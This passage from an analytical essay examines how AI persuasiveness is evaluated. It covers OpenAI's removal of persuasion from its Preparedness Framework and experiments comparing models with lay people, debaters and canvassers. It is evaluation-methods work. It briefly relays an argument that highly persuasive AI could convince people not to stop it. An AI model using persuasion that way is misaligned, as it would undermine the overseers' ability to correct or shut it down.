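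OpenAI had no direct test for the next risk level, which could have stopped a release, and seems to have treated the 95th percentile as a warning sign instead. Two of the three Zurich versions scored above that percentile by the researchers' own measure, but neither was anything like a country-wide change agent.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and dropped the Low and Medium levels for every risk, explaining that these levels had played no part in its operations. It would now closely track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to put it right. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these five criteria, but it did not go through them one by one.

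OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under the updated framework, OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them.

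Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", the status OpenAI gives to risks that it studies but doesn't yet track. He accepted that society could respond to some kinds of AI persuasion, but not that it could respond to a model that could convince almost anyone. He suspected that persuasion had failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, and argued that very persuasive AI could be irremediable in practice, because it might persuade people not to stop it and could even convince them that it wasn't dangerously persuasive.

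Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, told them OpenAI had ignored people who may be especially vulnerable, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them she worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approach it.

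An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the change. He said that persuasion is harder to define than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack and difficult to evaluate before release, so terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it. OpenAI's record supports his point that testing is difficult. But a risk that is hard to measure seems well suited to a research category, and OpenAI didn't put persuasion in one.

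The "net new" criterion doesn't explain the removal either, because it takes cost into account and OpenAI originally worried that models would make persuasion almost free. OpenAI has a better argument under the severity criterion, because no result from the Reddit tests comes close to showing that an influence campaign could do harm on the scale the framework requires.

### OpenAI's safety documents in 2026

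In September 2026, OpenAI's published rules still left persuasion out of the tracked categories. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force.

The closest OpenAI has come to reinstating persuasion as a risk category is the exploratory approach to harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. It published the framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

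Constantin linked the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that began that summer to Astra's cyberattack abilities, not to persuasion. The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a safety statement from 18 November 2026, cover containment, alignment, monitoring, misuse and incident response, but none mentions persuasion. Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which uses a baseline without AI instead of a ranking against human persuaders.

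## Comparisons with ordinary people

OpenAI compared its models with forum users whose skill and effort it couldn't control. Other researchers have recruited members of the public, given them the same persuasive task as an AI, and measured how persuasive each was. In 2024, AI roughly matched ordinary people at writing short arguments. By 2025, one model had beaten people who were paid for persuading their partners in live conversation, although another clearly beat them only when it argued for wrong answers.

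### One-off written arguments

In April 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test called *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It covered 28 policy topics on which few people have firm views, such as the regulation of AI companions, with a claim on each side of every topic. Three members of the public wrote about 250 words supporting each claim, knowing that the most persuasive author would receive a bonus. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated the claim again.

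The human arguments moved readers slightly more than those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Within each size class, newer Claude models were more persuasive than older ones. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that earlier research on political messages also found people and AI about equally persuasive when readers didn't know which had written the message.

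Anthropic averaged each model's score over four prompts. The most persuasive prompt overall allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Someone running a disinformation campaign would use the best prompt available, so the average probably understates what Claude 3 Opus could have done for them. The study may also understate how persuasive humans can be, since Anthropic pointed out that expert writers might have beaten both the models and the study's human writers.

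As an unusual control, Anthropic also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and almost nobody changed their answer. This suggests that few people responded carelessly, but it doesn't measure how much ratings drift when nobody argues. People are much surer about the freezing point of water than about AI companions, so their ratings of an unfamiliar policy might change without any argument. The comparison between Claude and the human writers is still valid, but the size of either one's persuasive effect is less certain.

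### Live debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in conversation, which allows a persuader to answer objections as a written argument can't. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the study began in December 2023. Software assigned the topic and the participant's side. Both debaters had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

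In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent without it. The researchers reported its lead in two ways that are easy to misread.

The first figure is an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 40% of people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent's side. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.21, which is a probability of 55%. GPT-4 would therefore persuade 15 more people in every hundred, rather than 81% more people. If only 10% agreed after debating a human, the same increase in odds would raise the figure to 17%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from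 26.0% to 160.7%, which in the first example corresponds to between 46% and 63% of people agreeing.

The second figure, 64.4%, is the same result converted into a win rate (1.812/2.812 = 0.644). If one person who debated GPT-4 were compared with one who debated a human, the person who debated GPT-4 would have moved further towards their opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The figure is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed, or the share of all comparisons it won. If a third of the comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win 43% of the total and lose 24%.

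Using a simpler method, the researchers calculated GPT-4's lead as 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone in the study took part in a debate, so this figure measures GPT-4's lead over humans, with no control group for comparison. In every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4, participants tended to finish closer to the side they had been defending. People who spend ten minutes making a case may convince themselves of it. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from preventing this, and the gap might be different in a study where participants only listened.

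Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, but the difference was not statistically significant (interval −16.2% to +77.3%). Human debaters with personal information did no better than those without it. The article originally concluded that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07, originally reported as 0.04). The study therefore shows that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than these human debaters, but not that personalisation was the reason.

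Length doesn't explain GPT-4's advantage, because the human debaters wrote more than it did. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A more serious concern is that the humans may not have tried hard. They were paid about $3.15 for a task that typically took 16 minutes, whether or not they persuaded anybody, and many had to defend a position they didn't hold. Personalised GPT-4 still had a significant lead when Salvi and colleagues compared it only with human debaters who already agreed with their assigned side, but they had no comparable check on motivation.

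### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success in a later experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

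For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for, and quiz takers earned one for each correct answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful advice. The humans and the AI had the same instructions to mislead, which allows the kind of comparison that the Zurich experiment on Reddit lacked.

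Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). A persuader with no influence would have scored about 50%, because persuaders were randomly assigned one of the two answers to defend. Relative to that baseline, Claude's effect was nearly twice that of the paid humans. The table shows the effect on the quiz takers' accuracy, on which their bonuses depended.

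| Quiz takers' partner | Correct answers | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 pp |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 pp |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 pp |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 pp |

People working alone got 70% of the questions right, so accuracy could rise by at most 30 points but fall by as many as 70. Claude's truthful arguments produced about two-fifths of the possible gain, and its deceptive arguments about a fifth of the possible loss. Claude's larger effect when arguing for wrong answers therefore doesn't mean that lying is more persuasive than telling the truth. Quiz takers still chose the right answer more than half the time when Claude misled them.

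Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave it roughly 4 points ahead by the tenth. Human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning. Claude's decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed its later advice less often, but those who had confidently rejected a human persuader's false argument did not. A test with a single question would have missed this decline and overstated how long Claude's lead lasts, at least among people who have reason to suspect that it is misleading them.

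Liu and colleagues also looked into why Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. It also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary confidence or length experimentally, so either could just be correlated with another feature of Claude's writing that made it persuasive.

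A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, produced a weaker result. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% to 28.2%), but not when it argued for right ones or overall. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison was not randomised, but it is still a reason not to generalise from Claude's result to all AI models.

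People's answers to quiz questions are also easier to change than their political views. Someone who is unsure about a trivia question and stands to earn money for the right answer has good reason to listen, and loses nothing important by changing their mind. In the campaign experiments, voters choosing between two familiar parties hardly changed their minds.

### Seven studies and an average of zero

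*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, combines the debate experiment and the Claude quiz with five other studies. Together, the studies include 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and human persuasion. The pooled Hedges' g, or the AI's lead in standard deviations, is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, this would be a lead of half a point, with an interval from about −1 to +2.

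The interval describes the average comparison and gives little information about how much individual comparisons differ. The meta-analysis also reports I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain. It is about 76%, so most of the variation reflects real differences in what the studies tested.

An average near zero can hide such differences. If AI were 0.2 SD more persuasive than people in half of all settings and 0.2 SD less persuasive in the other half, the pooled difference would be zero, but the choice between a person and an AI would matter in every setting. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the 12 comparisons as equally precise, suggests that the real spread may be about that large, with the true difference between about −0.2 and +0.2 SD in most settings. On the same 0 to 100 scale, 0.2 SD is 5 points, as much as the entire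 human effect in the invented trial.

Differences in model, format, topic and outcome measure could all contribute to this spread. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025, and seven used one-off messages rather than conversations. Some concerned health and others politics. The outcomes ranged from quiz answers to readers' opinions of how effective a message was, and those opinions have the same weakness as the grades in OpenAI's Reddit test.

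Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of AI model, format and topic. None made a significant difference when tested alone, but all three did when included in a single statistical model, and together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. For example, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was almost 0.5 SD lower in one-off messages than in conversations.

That estimate is fragile. When the researchers considered format alone, the difference was only 0.05 SD. In the combined model, GPT-3 also comes out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The model estimates six numbers from 12 results, and the effects of some factors are hard to separate. All the GPT-3 experiments used one-off messages, all the Claude experiments used conversations, and the GPT-4 experiments used conversations for politics and one-off messages for health. The researchers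 warn that the combined model may be fitting noise.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The pooled result is best read as a summary of early experiments, so its finding of no average difference can't be assumed to apply to later models.

### Conditions for a fair lay baseline

Human persuaders need a reason to try. Anthropic offered its writers a bonus for the best argument, Salvi and colleagues paid their debaters a flat fee, and Liu and colleagues paid for each success. Claude won in the quiz, which shows that an AI can beat people who have money at stake, but the experiment had no group on flat pay and so can't show how much the bonuses helped. Evaluators could find out by randomly assigning persuaders to different kinds of pay. For a model, the nearest equivalent to a bonus is a serious effort to find the instructions under which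 it persuades best. Comparing motivated people with a model's average over several prompts favors the people, while comparing unmotivated people with the model's best prompt favors the model.

An evaluation should let persuader and persuadee reply to each other, since this is how people use chatbots. It should also give human and AI persuaders the same time and the same rules about length, or at least report how much each wrote. The debate experiment held GPT-4 to a few sentences, while the quiz let Claude write five times as much as the human persuaders. Limiting the length of the AI's messages gives a better test of its arguments but removes an advantage it would have in real use, so an evaluator interested in misuse would also want the result without the limit.

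Persuadees in both groups should also be told the same thing about their partner, because people behave differently when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. In every conversation, an AI argued against the participant's view on a question such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

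The proposed explanation for the chatbot's advantage is that people see little point in arguing with it because they think its position is fixed. Arguing makes people produce reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. Tomaino reports that the advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the chatbot could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

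Other experiments agree with part of this account. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between one-off policy messages labelled as written by an AI and those labelled as written by a human, as Tomaino's explanation predicts when readers can't reply. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin, Kleinman and colleagues (2025) found that AI and human persuaders had similar effects in an experiment in Hebrew, even though participants knew when they were dealing with an AI. A study of conversations about conspiracy theories, reported by Dolan (2025) in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, is harder to reconcile with this account, because people changed their beliefs to a similar extent whether they thought they were talking to a machine or a person. Perhaps the label matters less when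 a conversation depends on evidence than when it concerns a preference, but no study here tests that directly.

The simplest way to give both groups the same information is to tell them nothing about their partner, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for both lay and expert persuaders, but people can still guess. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, about three-quarters of those facing GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, while those facing a human guessed no better than chance. Participants who believed they had debated an AI also moved further towards their opponent's position, although being persuaded may have led some of them to that belief. After the researchers adjusted for what participants believed about their opponent, personalised GPT-4's advantage in odds fell from 81.2% to 70.2%, so the belief could explain only a small part of the advantage.

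A more informative design would randomise whether the persuader is labelled as human or AI, as well as which it actually is. Researchers could then measure the difference in skill by comparing a human and an AI under the same label, and the effect of the label by comparing the same AI under both. If Tomaino's result holds for political topics, a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves could make them more persuasive.

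## Comparisons with champion debaters and professional canvassers

Organisations that need to change minds usually hire skilled persuaders, such as consultants who write campaign messages and fundraisers who knock on doors for charities, so an AI that is more persuasive than members of the public may still be less persuasive than the people already doing the work. In early comparisons, models from 2023 and 2024 were roughly as persuasive as experts. Newer models have clearly beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers in typed conversations, although much of their lead seems to come from how fast they write.

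### Political consultants and experienced debaters

In late 2023, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues asked GPT-4 and eight consultants from American political firms to write messages of under 200 words that would persuade a reader to accept a given position (*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, 2025). The positions were for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. The 4,955 participants, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, either read one message on each issue before answering questions or, as a control group, answered the questions without reading any messages.

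On average, GPT-4's messages moved readers 2 to 3 points further than the consultants' did on a 100-point scale. Almost all of this lead came from right-wing positions. GPT-4 led by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 3.4 when arguing for deportations and 6.3 when arguing against vaccine mandates. On the opposite positions its lead averaged less than 1 point, and none of the differences was significant.

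All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. Their right-wing messages were as long as their left-wing ones, so they don't seem to have put in less effort, but people may argue less well for positions they reject. GPT-4 matched the consultants on positions Democrats tend to hold and beat them on the others. Testing only right-wing positions would have shown an AI lead of about 4.6 points. The consultants also wrote in a format they may rarely use, without the weeks a campaign can spend on a message. They supplied only three messages for each position, so one weak message could have changed a result noticeably.

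Debates test a different kind of expertise. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged it without knowing who the debaters were.

Llama won 51.2% of the judgments and came sixth out of 21 on average score. With 500 judgments, the margin of error is at least 4 percentage points, so the contest was effectively a tie. Raters scored Llama higher than the humans for qualities such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. Their own opinions tended to shift towards the side they thought had won, whether Llama or a human had argued it. Judged debates may therefore be a reasonable guide to persuasion,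 though raters might have named a side the winner because it had changed their minds.

### Five groups of human persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg, who worked on both of these studies, also led the 2026 project with the UK AI Security Institute. Its four preregistered experiments (the researchers published their plans before collecting data) covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. Three measured attitudes to British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the policy conversations, the researchers told the models to rely on information, which earlier work had found to be the most effective strategy.

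Hackenburg and colleagues compared these models with five groups of people and made an effort to give the more skilled groups a chance of winning.

The random lay people were 132 members of the public recruited through Prolific to be representative of the UK. They earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the most persuasive tenth, and had no preparation.

The tournament winners came from a contest in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. Only the most persuasive advanced after each of four rounds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 took part. They earned £24 an hour plus a bonus for each conversation, which averaged £8 and depended on how their persuasiveness compared with the AI's. The best four also won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

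The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and every group then used those positions. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations. Their basic pay was £30 an hour, and they could earn the same kinds of bonus and prize as the tournament winners.

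The coached debaters were 43 of the same people, who returned after losing to the AI. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against it and read the instructions it had received. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written at any point in the conversation.

The professional canvassers were 19 people from a British fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. They earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes, but received no bonus for individual conversations. They saw the issues a week in advance.

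The table gives the results on policy attitudes, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

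The AI's effect was about 13 or 14 points throughout, so its lead depended mostly on which people it was compared with. Replacing random lay people with coached champions cuts the lead in half. The result doesn't show how much of that difference is due to talent, because the groups also differed in pay, advance notice and practice. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners despite having had thousands of conversations, perhaps because little of what they know applies to typing about pensions and museum exhibits.

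The AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in nearly every group of persuadees. No individual persuader matched it in the first two experiments, which produced 318 individual estimates, counting returning debaters twice. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, 4.0 below the AI. For every group of persuaders, the researchers estimated a chance of under 0.1% that a new member would beat the AI.

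That would place the AI above the 99.9th percentile of champion debaters, partly because persuaders within a group differed so little, with a typical standard deviation of only 0.7 points. But the spread among champion debaters is uncertain. They held only about 18 conversations each, and the researchers' statistical model showed no measurable difference between them, so the researchers used the spread from the other groups.

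After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The table's figure of 4.6 for the lead before coaching comes from a different statistical model, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.1. The debaters' gain explains only 1.0 point of the 1.9-point fall, so the AI must have done slightly worse in the second experiment.

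### The AI at human speed

In the first experiment, the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, more than five times as many, and began in less than a second.

To find out how much this difference in throughput mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI to the second experiment. Software delayed its replies by an average of 92 seconds, and the researchers instructed it to write messages as long as the debaters'. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day:

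requested length = (target average − share of sample collected × average length so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

Suppose the target average is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first half of the sample. The formula gives an average of (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words for the rest. In practice, the AI averaged about 55.

The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained version, so throughput can account for its entire lead over the best human group.

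Throughput accounts for much less of the AI's total effect than of its advantage over champions. Since the constrained AI did as well as the coached debaters, it must still have moved opinion by about 9.7 points, which is roughly 70% of what the unconstrained AI achieved and about 5 points more than the random lay people did. A platform that forced AI systems to write short messages slowly could remove their advantage over champions and still leave them far more persuasive than most of its users.

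The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered. Longer messages contain more argument, but a fast reply may hold the reader's attention. Testing the two limits separately would help evaluators, because fast replies are useful almost anywhere but longer messages only where people are willing to read them.

### Does the number of facts explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI present more facts. They used an automated system to pick out the checkable claims in each conversation and found that the unconstrained AI made about 37 and the constrained AI about 12.

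Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims is associated with the same increase in effect, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40.

The persuadees' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Limiting the AI lowered its ratings by about 12 points each for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the limited AI seemed more human.

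But the researchers randomised the limits on the AI, not the number of claims. Groups that made more claims also wrote more and covered more of the subject, and any of these differences could explain why they were more persuasive. An R² calculated from group averages also tends to be high because averaging removes most of the differences between individual conversations, so this result doesn't mean that the number of claims would predict 89% of the variation in how far individual people change their minds.

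The comparison between the constrained AI and the coached debaters is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. The reported changes imply that coaching raised the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12, a factor of three. The constrained AI still made about 2.6 times as many claims as the coached debaters, but they were equally persuasive. The debaters must have made up the difference some other way, perhaps by choosing better points or by answering more of what the persuadee had said.

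The researchers' own analysis doesn't rule this out. When it compares humans and AI making equal numbers of claims, humans are 1.4 points ahead with the constrained AI included (interval −0.1 to 3.0) and 0.9 points behind without it. Neither difference is statistically significant.

It also matters whether the claims are true. Counting only accurate claims lowers the R² from 0.89 to 0.75. False claims may persuade people too, but the automated fact-checker also makes mistakes, which would weaken the relationship. Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were much less accurate. An AI that is more persuasive than humans because it informs people poses a different kind of risk from one that invents evidence faster than anyone can check it, and the size of its lead in points doesn't distinguish the two.

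An experiment could test the theory by keeping messages the same length and randomising how many claims they contain. If the effect depended on the number of claims, evaluators could use that count as an inexpensive early warning for new models. The count would be misleading if the effect depended on length instead.

### Donations to charity

People can say they have changed their minds without acting any differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. Their fourth experiment therefore measured donations.

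Each persuadee received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

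The AI raised the share of the £1 bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, or about 7 pence.

The AI clearly did better than the canvassers, but how many times more effective it was is uncertain. The paper's first version, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), reported effects of 17.2 points for the AI and 6.4 for the canvassers, a ratio of nearly three. But the canvassers' interval ran from 0.0 to 12.8, so the AI could have been less than one and a half times as effective or many times more effective. The difference between them was estimated more precisely, at 10.8 points with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

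It is less clear why the AI succeeded. Persuadees rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, including six that nobody had told it to use. It may have used them all better. But higher ratings on every technique may instead reflect a general liking for the conversation, and persuadees who had just decided to donate had a reason to think well of whoever had asked them.

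Linch objects that the paper overstates this result, because the canvassers were raising fractions of a pound and real donation decisions may work differently. AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, while persuadees in the experiment could give at most £1, from a bonus they had just received. A good reason may be enough to persuade someone to give away part of a bonus, but a person asked for £36.50 has to decide whether they can afford it and whether they trust the person asking.

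The comparison is still fair, because the AI and the canvassers faced the same small stakes, but the objection limits what it can predict. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends to a decision with a small real cost, which is more than most persuasion studies show. Whether it would extend to a monthly donation or a vote is unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donations as low-stakes, and they could no longer detect an effect on giving at a follow-up months later.

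### Skill and deployed capability

AI was compared with the same people in both the tie with the coached debaters and the 4.1-point defeat, so which result is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Matching speed and length isolates skill by showing how well each side uses a given amount of text. This helps in understanding what models have learned and tracking progress between them. On this measure, AI systems were equal to some of the world's best debaters, who had about 16 hours of paid preparation. Belluzzo and colleagues found a similar result with a much older model in a format that gave both sides the same number of turns.

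A safety evaluator has more reason to use the unconstrained result. Nobody running a scam or an election campaign would slow an AI down to human speed, because speed is one reason to use an AI.

The unconstrained comparison tests the AI under realistic conditions. The humans should be tested that way too, but in these experiments they weren't. They couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing until their partner's reply arrived. They also had no help from AI during the conversation, although a campaign could easily provide it. The result is therefore best read as the AI's lead over experts who have to compose every message from scratch.

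An evaluator who wants to know what deployment would change should let each side work as it would in practice, with people speaking or using their usual scripts and AI writing at full speed. The result would be harder to explain because the two sides would differ in many ways at once, but it would be closer to the choice an organisation faces.

Hackenburg and colleagues justify an expert baseline on the grounds that AI could replace hired persuaders. If AI only matched crowd workers, a campaign with a good team would gain little from switching. If it beat the team, the campaign could persuade people more effectively in each conversation and hold far more conversations. They also argue that contests now decided by talent and effort could come to depend on who has access to the best AI.

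This is a good reason to test AI against experts, but the experiments only partly test how the two would do in a direct contest. The AI and the humans argued for the same position to different people, so neither had to answer the other. In an election or a courtroom, the audience hears both sides, and a skilled opponent can point out which of the 37 claims are false or irrelevant. The Oxford-style debates are closer to that situation, and neither side came out ahead. But they used Llama 3.1, which is much older than the models in the 2026 experiments, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with the format. A debate between a current model and a coached champion in front of undecided people would be more informative than either study.

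With an expert baseline, the warning can also come too late. Evaluators who waited for AI to beat champions would have ignored models that were already more persuasive than the public. The constrained AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters but about twice as persuasive as a random lay person.

### Spoken persuasion

The text format helps the AI because people type much more slowly than they speak. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 words in the time they took to type 54. The AI's average message would take about two minutes to read aloud, and few people would listen for that long without interrupting. If the AI's lead over experts comes from producing more words in the same time, most of that lead could disappear in speech.

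OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the most direct test, in which more than 3,800 Americans listened to recordings or held spoken conversations about politics. The AI's conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and its recordings had 78% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and narrowly medium for text. This is what the throughput explanation would predict, but the voice may also have sounded less natural than later ones, and the result may not hold for current models.

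Phone scams offer another spoken comparison between AI and humans. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports a survey experiment in which 4,100 American adults heard recordings or read transcripts of fraudulent calls. AI callers did about as well as human ones. How persuasive the caller seemed was the best predictor of whether people would comply, whether or not they thought the caller was an AI. But the recordings couldn't respond to the listener, and nobody stood to lose any money.

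In a larger experiment, described in *The Sound of Persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2026), Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and his colleagues had AI callers talk live to 4,300 Americans and try to change their views on a political topic. The topics were government spending on defence and on aid to the poor, according to Dolan (2026) in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. The researchers randomly gave the caller a male or female voice and kept its instructions the same. No human caller could reliably switch between male and female voices while keeping everything else the same.

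The Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) reports that the calls used GPT-4o and lasted two or three minutes, and that people's views moved towards the caller's side on average. The gender of the voice made no difference overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with gender stereotypes. Век describes that last finding as exploratory.

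The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people by phone in much less time than the 14 minutes of a typical text conversation in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. It can't show whether a human caller would have done better, because it included none. Adding professional callers with the same brief would provide the spoken comparison that the field lacks. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), another study of voice conversations, says there is little evidence comparing spoken AI with humans or with AI in text.

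Meeting in person might help human persuaders for reasons other than speed, such as building trust or showing sympathy. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this, but cite large studies that found only a small advantage for video over text and no benefit from adding careful, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. Those results make it less likely that a human face alone would close the gap. They don't cover persuaders the audience already knows, and the researchers say the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to someone the audience trusts.

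Text is still a realistic setting for some persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the November elections, sometimes to persuade voters. The text comparison is right for this use because the people such a system replaces would also be typing.

### An audience that isn't paid to listen

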